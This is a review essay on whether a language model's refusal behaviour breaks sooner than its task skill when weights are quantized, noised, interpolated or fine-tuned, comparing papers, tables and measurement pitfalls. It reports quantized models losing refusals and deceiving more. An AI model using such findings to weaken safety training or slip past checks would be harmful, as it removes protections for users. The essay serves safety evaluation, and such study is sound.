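# Whether safety is more fragile than capability when a language model's weights are perturbed

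## Safety scores, task scores and changes to a model's weights

A large language model's weights are the several billion numbers, set by training, that determine what it writes. Developers train a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which has most of the finished model's knowledge and skill but does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse such requests. For this safety training, developers use example replies or comparisons between better and worse replies. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a relatively small but targeted adjustment of the pretrained weights. The weights saved at the end of the process are called the aligned checkpoint.

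Many users run language models whose weights have been rounded to save memory or mixed with another model's. Researchers also add random noise to weights as a test. Such changes can damage a model's refusals, its skill at tasks, or both. It is an open question whether refusals fail under smaller changes than task skill does. Most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download.

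Suppose a clinic wants to run a 7-billion-parameter chat model on its own hardware because patient records may not leave the building. The model needs about 14 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and roughly a quarter of that at 4 bits. The clinic downloads a 4-bit copy, finds that it scores almost the same as the original on a medical exam, and puts it to work without checking whether it still refuses harmful requests. According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), people usually check only the capability of the 4-bit copies on phones and laptops.

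Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, measured both accuracy and refusals for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight chat model. At 4 bits, its accuracy on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam fell from 59.6% to 58.9%. Its refusal rate on 450 harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, or about 30 fewer refusals. The drop in refusals is roughly twice its standard error if the two runs are treated as independent samples, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B lost 11% of its score on a second medical exam and refused slightly more often, though the keyword list used to count refusals may have produced that increase.

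### What the scores measure

Most studies report safety as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils according to some judge, so a lower ASR means a safer model. The judge may be a person, another language model or a list of refusal phrases such as "I cannot". In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) sent each altered model 80 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful unless the reply contained a refusal phrase from their list. The ASR also depends on the judge. Liu and colleagues used three judges on the same unaltered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got ASRs of 10.7%, 8.3% and 13.3%.

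A capability score is accuracy on a task benchmark, for instance in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Perplexity is a quicker check that needs no tasks. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in a reference text. Liu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.3 on Wikipedia text for the unaltered Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it had to pick among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, but it does not directly measure refusal.

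### Three ways to change the weights

Write θ for the aligned checkpoint, as one long list of numbers. The simplest perturbation is **random noise**, θ + αd, where d is a list of random numbers of the same length and α sets the size of the step. Peng and colleagues draw d from a Gaussian distribution and then rescale it layer by layer, so that the part of d that belongs to layer i has the same norm (the square root of the sum of squares) as the weights of that layer:

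dᵢ → (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

After this step, α is relative to each layer's norm, so at α = 0.1 every layer has moved by a tenth of its norm. Peng and colleagues scan α from −0.5 to 0.5 because they find that chat models break completely beyond half the norm.

The rescaling comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. In many networks, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged. A step of fixed size barely disturbs the enlarged layer but may severely disrupt the shrunken one, so two networks with identical behaviour can appear to differ greatly in their sensitivity to noise. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that, for networks of this type, the loss around a solution can be made to look arbitrarily steep without changing what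 the network computes. This matters more when comparing two models or two papers than when testing refusal and mathematics on the same altered weights. For example, Liu and colleagues add noise of the same absolute scale, σ, to every weight, and converting their σ into an α requires knowing the norms of the layers.

**Quantization** stores each weight in fewer bits. In the 4-bit format that Kaya mainly studies, the software divides the weights into groups of 64, places sixteen evenly spaced levels across each group's range, and rounds every weight to the nearest level. The quantized model's weights are θ + E, where θ is the original weights and E is the rounding error. *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this view of quantization as one of many perturbations that one could construct by hand.

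The same checkpoint in the same format always gives the same E, but a different format gives a different E, even at the same number of bits. AWQ and GPTQ, two widely used methods, choose the rounded values with the help of sample text, so each produces its own E. An ordinary 4-bit build shows the effect of only one size of perturbation. Kaya therefore plotted a curve by building models of the form θ + aE, with a equal to −1, ½ and 2 as well as the real value of 1. For comparison, Kaya also built matched perturbations, which are the same size as the real rounding error but have a shuffled or Gaussian pattern.

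**Interpolation** needs a second model with the same architecture. Researchers test the mixtures (1−t)θ₀ + tθ₁ as t goes from 0 to 1, where θ₀ is the aligned checkpoint and θ₁ is the other model. This moves the weights from θ₀ in the direction θ₁ − θ₀, which is far from random because training produced it. In a space of billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular one, so a model that tolerates random noise may still be very sensitive to a step towards θ₁.

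Some studies add **activation noise**, random numbers injected into the model's internal signals while it runs, instead of changing the weights. Changing the weights can also add noise to these signals. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, adding noise D to the weights gives (W + D)x = Wx + Dx, which is the original signal Wx plus noise Dx. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) states that if a layer's inputs have a similar average size from one sample to the next, noise in the weights acts like noise in the layer's bias (a constant the layer adds to its output), scaled up by the input.

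But Dx is a fixed function of x. Once the weights are altered, the same input always produces the same disturbance, whereas activation noise is usually drawn afresh at each step. The effects also differed in Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which measured ASR with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Weight noise that raised perplexity to 20.8 gave an ASR of 22%, while activation noise that raised perplexity to a similar level, 22.3, gave an ASR of 63%. Results from activation noise are therefore only indirect evidence about changes to weights.

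### How far the weights can move

To say which ability gives way first, one needs a number for how much change each can stand. Let S be any score for which higher is better, such as accuracy, or 1 − ASR. The width of S is the largest α up to which

S(θ) − average over d of S(θ + αd) ≤ τ,

where τ is a tolerance that the researcher picks, say five points. The formula adapts a definition from Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, who call the region in which a score stays nearly constant a basin.

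Older definitions of width in neural network research did not average over directions. *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* (2022) restates one that uses the radius of the largest ball around the trained weights within which the error never rises by more than a set amount, so the worst direction determines the width. Chen and colleagues looked for that direction and found that even a very small step along it ruined every ability they tested, including refusal and mathematics. A width defined this way would be close to zero for every ability and could not be used to rank them.

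Averaging over directions can hide a sudden collapse in refusal, because if the collapse comes at a somewhat different α in each direction, the average will slope gently. It is also unclear how many directions are enough. Peng and colleagues tried eight for an overall safety index and found that three gave nearly the same average, and Chen and colleagues report that different random directions give almost identical curves. But three is probably too few when the effects are only a few points. Kaya tested six shuffled or Gaussian perturbations of Llama-3.2-3B, all as large as its 4-bit rounding error, and the resulting changes in its compliance with jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around refusal) ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points.

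The tolerance can matter even more than the sampling. Here are two invented curves, with each score as a percentage of its value at the unaltered checkpoint:

| α | Refusal score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 95 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.225 | 50 | 77.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 75 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 70 |

The refusal score is flat up to α = 0.20 and then drops steeply, while the task score loses one point for every 0.01 increase in α. With a tolerance of 5 points, refusal has a width of about 0.20 and the task score a width of 0.05, so refusal looks four times as robust. With a tolerance of 30 points, the widths are about 0.215 for refusal and 0.30 for the task score, so refusal looks more fragile. The order flips at a tolerance of about 21 points. Both comparisons use the same models and measurements, and nothing about the models makes 5 points a more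 correct choice than 30.

### Sooner, further, more abruptly

"Safety is more fragile than capability" can mean at least three things, and papers often run them together.

"More fragile" can mean that safety drops *sooner*, so that a smaller perturbation pushes the safety score past a stated tolerance than the task score. To show this, researchers need to measure both scores at a series of increasing perturbation sizes.

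"More fragile" can mean that safety drops further than capability under the same perturbation. This is the most that a single quantized build can show. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), a 4-bit GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B kept its text-quality score to within a hundredth of a point, while its refusal rate fell by 20.9 points. Of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds in that study, seven lost at least 10 points of refusal while text quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points. Anyone who tested only quality would have approved all seven. But a single build can't show how refusal changed as the perturbation grew. Refusal may have started falling at the smallest rounding error, or it may have held until the error was almost as large as 4-bit quantization produces. The thresholds of 2 points for quality and 10 for refusal are sensible for finding dangerous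 builds, but they don't compare the ranges of perturbation sizes over which the two scores hold.

It can also mean that safety drops *more abruptly*, which is a claim about the shape of the curve. In 2024, Peng and colleagues reported a pattern of this sort, in which safety stayed flat up to a step-like drop while task scores declined gradually from the start. An abrupt drop can come late. In the invented curves, refusal falls far more abruptly than the task score, and it has fallen further once α passes about 0.21, but the task score is the first to drop by any tolerance below 21 points.

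Researchers have arrived at three answers. One is that safety fails before capability. Liu and colleagues suspect that safety training leaves a sharp boundary between refusing and complying, and that even small, untargeted disturbances can push a model across it. Another is that safety is at least as robust as capability. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that refusal survives as much random noise as general knowledge does in their Llama and Qwen models, but much less in their Mistral model. The third, which Kaya's experiments favour, is that neither is generally more fragile, because the effect on refusal depends on the model and on the exact pattern of the change to its weights.

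## The case that safety fails before capability

People who think safety fails first often start from how quantization works. Standard post-training quantization (PTQ) methods choose the rounded weights that keep each layer's output as close as possible to the original's, and developers then check the result by perplexity and task accuracy. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* that neither step protects refusal. This procedure counts an error that turns a refusal into compliance the same as an equally large error that nobody would notice.

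Perplexity is an especially weak check of safety. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026), from a project that tests quantized models, points out that common patterns dominate the average, while safety-relevant behaviour makes up a tiny part of it. Suppose one token in 10,000 decides whether a model refuses, and quantization cuts the probability of the right token there from 99% to under 1%. The negative log probability of that token rises by about 5. Averaged over 10,000 tokens, the rise is 0.0005, which would move a perplexity of 8.280 to about 8.284. The perplexity would be the same to two decimal places even though the model had stopped refusing.

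This explains why a loss of refusal could go unnoticed, but not why refusal should suffer more than other abilities. Those who hold this view argue that refusal suffers more because safety training changes so little of the model. According to Wee and colleagues, the safety signal is often sparse and lies mainly where the aligned model's predictions differ from the base model's. Knowledge and language skill come from pretraining. Banterhearts concludes that, once the weights are rounded past a certain point, a model can keep its knowledge, and may even format its answers better, while losing the ability to refuse in a recognisable way.

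Wee and colleagues' measurements on Llama-3.1-8B fit this account well. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, the base model scored 50.3% and the aligned model 62.6%. The two models scored almost the same on 11 ordinary tasks, at 67.2% and 68.0%. Storing the aligned model's weights and activations in 4 bits with a method called DuQuant lowered its SafetyBench score to 51.6%, erasing about nine tenths of the gain from fine-tuning. Its accuracy on the ordinary tasks fell by 5.7 points, to 62.3%.

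A modified quantization objective pulls the quantized model's predictions towards the aligned model's and pushes them away from the base model's. This method reached 60.1% on SafetyBench, against 57.5% for the best existing method tested, with practically the same task accuracy (65.5% and 65.3%). Some of the lost safety was therefore avoidable at the same number of bits, and was not simply a result of the model becoming less capable.

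The results for Llama-2-7B fit this pattern less well. With three of the four better existing methods, its SafetyBench score fell by fewer points than its task accuracy did. Also, SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick the safe answer from a list, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

### Rounding and noise in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B

Liu and colleagues measured refusal directly, and they tested the same checkpoint, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, under both rounding and weight noise. For each altered copy, they recorded perplexity, mean accuracy on 11 standard tasks, and three versions of the attack success rate (ASR). All three versions use requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, but they score the replies differently. One uses HarmBench's own classifier, which judges whether a reply does what the request asked, another uses Llama Guard 3, and the third uses a list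 of refusal phrases.

| Change to the weights | Perplexity | Mean accuracy, 11 tasks | ASR, HarmBench classifier | ASR, Llama Guard 3 | ASR, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.28 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.03 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Noise, σ = 1 | 10.43 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Noise, σ = 1.5 | 13.89 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
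| Noise, σ = 2 | 20.75 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |

With 4-bit weights, the model lost 2.5 points of accuracy and, by the HarmBench classifier, fulfilled about twice as many harmful requests (63 successes out of 300, up from 32). If the runs count as independent samples, that difference is about 3.5 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. The other two measures rose by nearly as much. Storing the activations in 4 bits as well did far more damage, reducing accuracy to 56.0% and raising the Llama Guard ASR to 37.0%.

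With random noise, accuracy and ASR changed by more similar amounts. At σ = 1 the model lost 2.9 points of accuracy, slightly more than it did with 4-bit weights, yet the three ASRs rose by only 2.7 to 4.0 points. A point of accuracy and a point of ASR may not represent equal damage, but rounding and noise reduced accuracy by nearly the same amount, and rounding raised the ASR roughly three times as much. The fragility that Liu and colleagues found therefore depends heavily on the kind of change made to the weights.

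The noise results also don't show that refusal fails at a lower noise level than accuracy. With a tolerance of 5 points, accuracy fails between σ = 1 and σ = 1.5. Refusal fails in the same interval when measured by Llama Guard or refusal phrases. When measured by the HarmBench classifier, it holds until σ = 1.5, where the ASR is up by exactly 5 points. Three noise levels are too few to tell which fails first. By σ = 2, however, refusal has degraded more than accuracy on two of the three measures, which rise by 14 and 15 points while accuracy falls by 7.8 points.

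Liu and colleagues give no unit for σ, so the size of the noise is unclear. It can't be a standard deviation of 1 in the weights' own units. Most weights in a model of this kind are a few hundredths or smaller, so the noise would be far larger than the weights, and the model would hardly keep 65% accuracy. Thousandths would be a plausible unit, but that is a guess. Without the unit, a reader could not convert σ into α, even if they knew the norms of the layers.

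Liu and colleagues report these tests only for Llama in their main text. Their appendix has the same tests for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, where the gap mostly disappears. The unaltered Qwen2 is much less safe than Llama, with an ASR of 29.7% by the HarmBench classifier. With 4-bit weights, its accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.2%, while its ASR fell by about 2 points on two measures and stayed the same on the third. At σ = 1.5, it had lost 6.2 points of accuracy, and no ASR had risen by more than 3.1 points. Even at σ = 2, where it had lost 8.8 points of accuracy, the ASRs had changed by −4.8, +8.3 and +6.6 points. Qwen2's lower initial safety does not explain this, since the unaltered model refused about 70% of the requests and its ASR could have risen much further.

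A high ASR can reflect a broken model rather than an unsafe one. In an extreme case in the appendix, storing both weights and activations in 4 bits raised Qwen2's perplexity from 7.6 to more than 3,200. The broken model's ASR was 100% by the refusal-phrase measure, 72% by Llama Guard and 0% by the HarmBench classifier. The refusal-phrase measure counts gibberish as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrases, even though it is useless for doing harm. Llama at σ = 2 may show a milder version of this effect, since its ASR had risen by 15 points on the refusal-phrase measure but only 6 on the HarmBench classifier. Some of the lost refusals were probably replaced by poor answers rather than by useful harmful ones.

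### Builds that keep their text quality and lose refusals

Kadadekar looked for the same kind of failure in 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models from four families, with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters. Forty use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp and Ollama, at up to seven precision levels from 16 bits per weight down to a nominal 2. The other eleven are the AWQ and GPTQ builds. Six of the 51 are baselines, and the remaining 45 are altered models.

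Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden-danger" case if it stays within the 2-point limit on quality but loses at least 10 points of refusal. If quality falls by between 2 and 5 points instead, the build is a near case. The rule measures quality with BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer. Nine builds were hidden-danger cases, and one was a near case.

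| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
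| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2-bit (Q2_K) | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near case) | GGUF, 2-bit (Q2_K) | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The model in the table's top row refused 94% of harmful requests before quantization and 25% afterwards, yet its quality score rose. Kadadekar also checked whether any quality score could give even a rough warning of lost safety. For each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. A rule of thumb learned on one model could therefore mislead someone deciding whether to release another.

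Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), which analyses the same 51 combinations, goes further and states that safety degrades faster than quality in most of them. Its evidence is that the safety score moved by more points than the quality score in 37 of the 45 altered models. This count is weak evidence because it ignores the direction of the change, so a model that began to refuse more could add to it. It also compares an average similarity score, which tends to move slowly, with a refusal rate based on yes-or-no verdicts.

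### What happened to MMLU and ARC

The rises in BERTScore are hard to accept as real improvements. Rounding discards information, and there is no obvious reason why it would make a model's summaries and answers 8 points better. Banterhearts attributes the rises to degenerate output that happens to resemble the reference texts. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference, doubled from 0.27 to 0.54. The text also became more repetitive, with the share of distinct four-word sequences falling from 99.6% to 84.8%. Similarity to a reference is a poor measure of capability, because a reply can resemble the right answer and still be wrong.

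Kadadekar set aside two ordinary benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge) and ARC (school science), and left them out of the quality scores. Banterhearts gives their results for the five hidden-danger builds that use AWQ or GPTQ and have up to about 3 billion parameters:

| Model and format | MMLU before → after | ARC before → after | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | 31.2% → 43.5% | 44.0% → 45.5% | −61.8 |
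| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 31.2% → 33.3% | 44.0% → 37.0% | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | 54.7% → 63.5% | 70.5% → 70.0% | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 54.7% → 53.0% | 70.5% → 66.5% | −20.9 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | 38.9% → 54.4% | 8.0% → 71.0% | −55.5 |

With 285 MMLU questions and 200 ARC questions, a change of 4 or 5 points is about one standard error, so none of these scores clearly fell. Several rises are as implausible as the BERTScores, which weakens the strong support the benchmarks would otherwise give Kadadekar. Quantization can't have given Phi-2 new knowledge of school science. The model scored 8% before quantization, far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably knew many answers but gave them in a form the scoring program couldn't read. Banterhearts reaches the same conclusion and warns against treating these accuracies as a sign of quality. The most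 believable row is the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B, which answered five fewer MMLU questions and eight fewer ARC questions correctly, while its refusal rate fell by 20.9 points.

Even in this row, the comparison mixes changes in format and software, because Banterhearts ran the baselines and all other GGUF models in Ollama but the AWQ and GPTQ builds in Transformers. According to its report, the differences in results may come from the format, the software or both, and the study did not try to separate them. Programs can differ in how they wrap a request before passing it to the model, for instance in the markers that show where the user's turn begins. Such a difference could plausibly both improve the format of Phi-2's answers and weaken its refusals, even without rounding. Phi-2 is also an odd test of safety training, because Microsoft released it without any.

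AWQ and GPTQ also stored weights less precisely, at about 4.0 bits per weight, compared with about 4.85 for Q4_K_M, the usual 4-bit GGUF format. On the four smaller models, Q4_K_M lowered refusal rates by 3 to 10 points, far less than AWQ or GPTQ did. Coarser rounding may explain part of the difference, as may the sample text that AWQ and GPTQ use to choose the rounded values. Here that text was 128 Wikipedia passages, which are unlikely to include many harmful requests or refusals. However, Wee and colleagues also used 128 samples of Wikipedia text and still recovered some safety by changing the objective.

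Another difficulty is that the refusal rates come from a keyword list. In the builds that lost the most, the remaining refusals opened in more varied ways and ran longer, which would make a keyword list more likely to miss them. The losses in the worst cases were smaller when a judge model classified the responses. *Technical Report 134 v3*, from the same project, reports that the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B lost 68 points by keyword and 44 by judge. For the GPTQ build of Phi-2, the refusal rate measured by the judge fell from 70.0% to 41.9%, a loss of 28 points instead of 55. These losses are still very large, so changed wording cannot explain all of the decline.

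The evidence for the smaller losses is weaker. The Mistral-7B baseline refused 23.6% of harmful requests by the keyword list and 91.3% by the judge, so the list was missing most of Mistral's refusals even before the rounding was made coarser. By keyword, Llama-3.2-3B in the Q4_K_M format appeared to lose safety alone, since its refusal rate fell by 10.0 points while its MMLU and ARC scores did not change. But the judge found no change larger than 2.7 points in any of the six Q4_K_M models.

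Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 responses. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten cases changed category. This agreement between the two model judges does not resolve their disagreement with the keyword list. Under the first judge's labels, no 3-bit GGUF model changed by more than 8.2 points, so the Llama-3.2-1B case in that format would miss the 10-point threshold.

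Only 34 models, all GGUF, were run with the same software as their baselines. Two of them are hidden-danger cases and one is a near case. All three are at a nominal 2 or 3 bits, and their refusal rates, scored by keyword, fell by 11 to 14 points. The two 7-billion-parameter models among the three were compared with 8-bit baselines, so their measured losses exclude any refusals lost between 16 and 8 bits. Hidden danger is fairly rare in this cleaner subset, but still worth testing for.

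### Other 4-bit models and noise in the activations

Other work on 4-bit models avoids some of these problems. Twagirayezu and Mitra found that Qwen2.5-7B lost refusals even though its medical exam accuracy held up best among their five models. Ranking the models by retained accuracy would therefore have wrongly suggested that its safety was the least affected. But safety in their study depended more on the model than on quantization. Before quantization, the five models' refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a wider spread than any change quantization caused.

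*Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports a kind of failure that refusal tests miss. At 4 bits, models deceived significantly more often on a benchmark of deceptive behaviour, and they also fulfilled more unsafe requests. Instruction-following, refusal and deception did not decline in step, which is consistent with the view that safety can fail separately. But capability declined too. Success on ordinary, harmless chat requests fell far more than the score on an instruction-following benchmark, so whether capability seems to survive can depend on which of the two tests is used.

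In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) added activation noise to several open-weight models. Harmful output rose by up to 27%, while chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering, stayed largely intact. Reasoning is a more demanding check than perplexity or text similarity, and one might have expected it to break first, because an error in an early step can spoil everything after it.

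Liu and colleagues' own tests with activation noise are less clear-cut. At the lowest noise level, Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 2.8 points of accuracy and its ASRs rose by 3 to 4 points. At the second-highest level, the Llama Guard ASR had risen by 29 points, but accuracy had dropped by 10.9. Noise strong enough to seriously weaken this model's refusals also clearly hurt its performance on ordinary tasks. These results may differ from Shahani and colleagues' because of the models, the tasks or the layers that received the noise. Both sets of results are only indirect evidence about changes to weights.

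Quantization does not always reduce refusal. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found that 4-bit weights left attack success unchanged or lowered it in seven of nine models. Of the three models Kaya compared, Llama-3.2-3B, which is also in Kadadekar's table, lost the least capability at 4 bits, as measured by the probability it gave to the original model's harmless replies. Its responses to jailbreak prompts changed the most, but it complied with fewer of those prompts after quantization.

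At most, this evidence shows that safety can fail while common utility measures barely change. Liu and colleagues' 4-bit Llama-3-8B is the best example, because three measures of refusal agree and the comparison uses task accuracy instead of text similarity. That is enough reason to test refusal directly after every change to a model's weights, and Kadadekar claims no more than this. The broader claim, that refusal is generally the first ability a model loses, would also need to hold for models like Qwen2-7B.

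## The case that safety is at least as robust as capability

The main evidence that refusal holds up well comes from adding random noise to weights. Peng and colleagues, who provided the first such evidence, found that an aligned checkpoint sits in a flat region, where nearby models are about as safe. They called this region a "safety basin". Researchers already knew that fine-tuning a model on ten harmful examples could undo its safety training, so small changes to the weights in any direction could have made the model less safe.

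Peng and colleagues tested four chat models: LLaMA2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 (which other developers built on LLaMA2's base model), LLaMA3-8B-instruct and version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-instruct. They moved each model's weights twenty steps along a random direction and sent every altered copy 80 requests from AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. The unaltered models refused almost all of the full set. By the refusal-phrase measure, LLaMA2 fulfilled one request, LLaMA3 two, Mistral six and Vicuna thirteen. Altered copies near the checkpoint stayed about as safe as the originals. Further out, the attack success rate rose so steeply that Peng and colleagues compare it to a step function.

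The list of refusal phrases does not seem to cause this shape. Peng and colleagues got similarly shaped curves when they repeated the test with Llama Guard 2 as the judge, and again with a different set of requests based on eleven uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit.

The suddenness of the drop is less certain. With twenty steps between α = −0.5 and α = 0.5, neighbouring copies are 0.05 apart, or 5% of each layer's norm, so a decline spread over several percent of the norm would look sudden.

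### Depth, width and the system prompt

Peng and colleagues summarise each model's basin in an index called VISAGE, which averages 100 minus the ASR (in percent) over the altered copies, leaving out any copy whose ASR is 100%. LLaMA2-7B-chat scores 85.3. The index is useful for comparing how safe the neighbourhoods of two checkpoints are, but it does not measure how far the safe region extends. As written, the formula gives a perfect 100 both to a model that refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and nothing beyond it, and to one that refuses everything up to α = 0.4. Peng and colleagues describe the index as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work. Their curves show that a flat region exists, but the paper doesn't measure its size in a way that allows comparison with capability.

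The index also depends on the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's message. LLaMA2's default system prompt explicitly tells the model not to give harmful answers. Peng and colleagues recalculated the index for six models after removing the default prompt, and again after replacing it with LLaMA2's:

| Model | Default prompt | No prompt | LLaMA2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
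| LLaMA3-8B-instruct | none exists | 81.1 | 90.4 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 82.0 | 56.1 | 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 74.1 | 20.8 | 85.7 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Elsewhere in the paper, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scores 73.3 with its default prompt instead of 77.4, probably because the random directions were different. But the older Mistral model lost 53 points when Peng and colleagues removed its prompt. Some of that loss may not reflect sensitivity to noise, since a model that readily complies without a prompt will have a low index even if noise changes nothing. Either way, much of the altered Mistral copies' safety came from a few lines of text. LLaMA2 and LLaMA3 are better evidence that the weights themselves can preserve refusal under a fair amount of noise.

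Without its system prompt, Vicuna's unaltered checkpoint was a local peak in attack success rate, so some slightly noisy copies refused harmful requests more often than the original did. This is not what one would expect from a flat basin. Peng and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's developers rarely trained it on conversations without a system prompt.

### What the altered models write

A high ASR far from the checkpoint could mean that the model has stopped producing language, as in Liu and colleagues' broken 4-bit Qwen2. To check this, Peng and colleagues measured the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B-chat on 80 everyday prompts along one random direction. Perplexity stayed low for α between −0.4 and 0.4, so the model was both fluent and unsafe over part of the range.

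They also printed sample replies to two prompts from five points along a direction. One prompt is a simple arithmetic problem about a start-up's spending, with the answer $12,000. The other asks for a tutorial on making and spreading computer viruses.

| α | Spending question | Request for a virus tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| −0.25 | Correct | Complies |
| 0 | Correct | Refuses |
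| 0.25 | Calls the question unclear | Refuses |
| 0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |

At α = −0.25, the model no longer refuses but can still do the arithmetic. At α = 0.25, an equally large step in the opposite direction, it still refuses but has trouble with the sum. Two prompts can't establish which ability is more robust, but they show that testing only one sign of α along a single direction could support either answer. This is a good reason to average over both signs and several directions before ranking abilities.

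The reply at α = −0.25 is also less alarming than the word "complies" suggests. It offers guidelines, then advises the reader to start by identifying the needs of the person or organisation they want to help. A keyword list counts this as a successful attack, though nobody could build a virus from it. Peng and colleagues place the edge of the safety basin where refusal phrases disappear. The model might become useful for doing harm only at a larger perturbation, or not at all if its general competence fails first.

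### Whether task scores decline from the start

Peng and colleagues contrast the basin with task scores, which they say are highest at the unaltered checkpoint and decline gradually from there. If this is right, it strongly supports the view that refusal is robust, at least if the tolerance is small.

The evidence for the capability half of the contrast is thin. It comes from one model, LLaMA2-7B-chat, perturbed along one random direction and tested on three of the 57 subjects in MMLU. MMLU's test set has 100 questions on abstract algebra, 100 on US foreign policy and 204 on high-school US history. On foreign policy, the model scored slightly higher at α = 0.15 than at the checkpoint. On abstract algebra, its score peaked at α = 0.2, perhaps level with its score at the checkpoint. So only the history curve might clearly show the pattern that Peng and colleagues describe.

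The peaks away from the checkpoint may be due to chance. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 50%, one standard error is 5 percentage points. Some of that error cancels because every altered copy answers the same questions, but a flat, slightly noisy curve measured at about twenty places will usually be highest somewhere other than the middle. The same noise makes it hard to show that accuracy peaks at the checkpoint. Abstract algebra is also a poor choice because a 7-billion-parameter chat model from 2023 probably scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing, which leaves little room for its score to fall.

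Peng and colleagues conclude that the basin shape is unique to safety. Their foreign policy result fits that conclusion badly, because accuracy at α = 0.15 had not yet fallen below its starting value, which looks more like a flat region than a gradual decline from the start. Their data don't rule out a gradual decline on other tasks, but three short exams on one model are too few to support a general rule about capability.

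In April 2026, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues still described safety as collapsing like a step function at the edge of the basin, with very little gradual decline, in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They averaged the VISAGE index over 100 random directions instead of three and got 78.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 67.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. They chose a different range of α for each model, so these scores can't be compared directly with each other or with the 2024 scores.

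Bach and colleagues' more useful result is about how ordinary fine-tuning changes the basin. They took 15,000 harmless instruction-and-answer examples and calculated how strongly each one would push the model's weights during training. They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples each. The index fell from 78.5 to 65.5 after training on examples near the middle of the range, to 57.0 with a random selection, and to 48.8 with the examples that had the strongest push. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order, with smaller drops.

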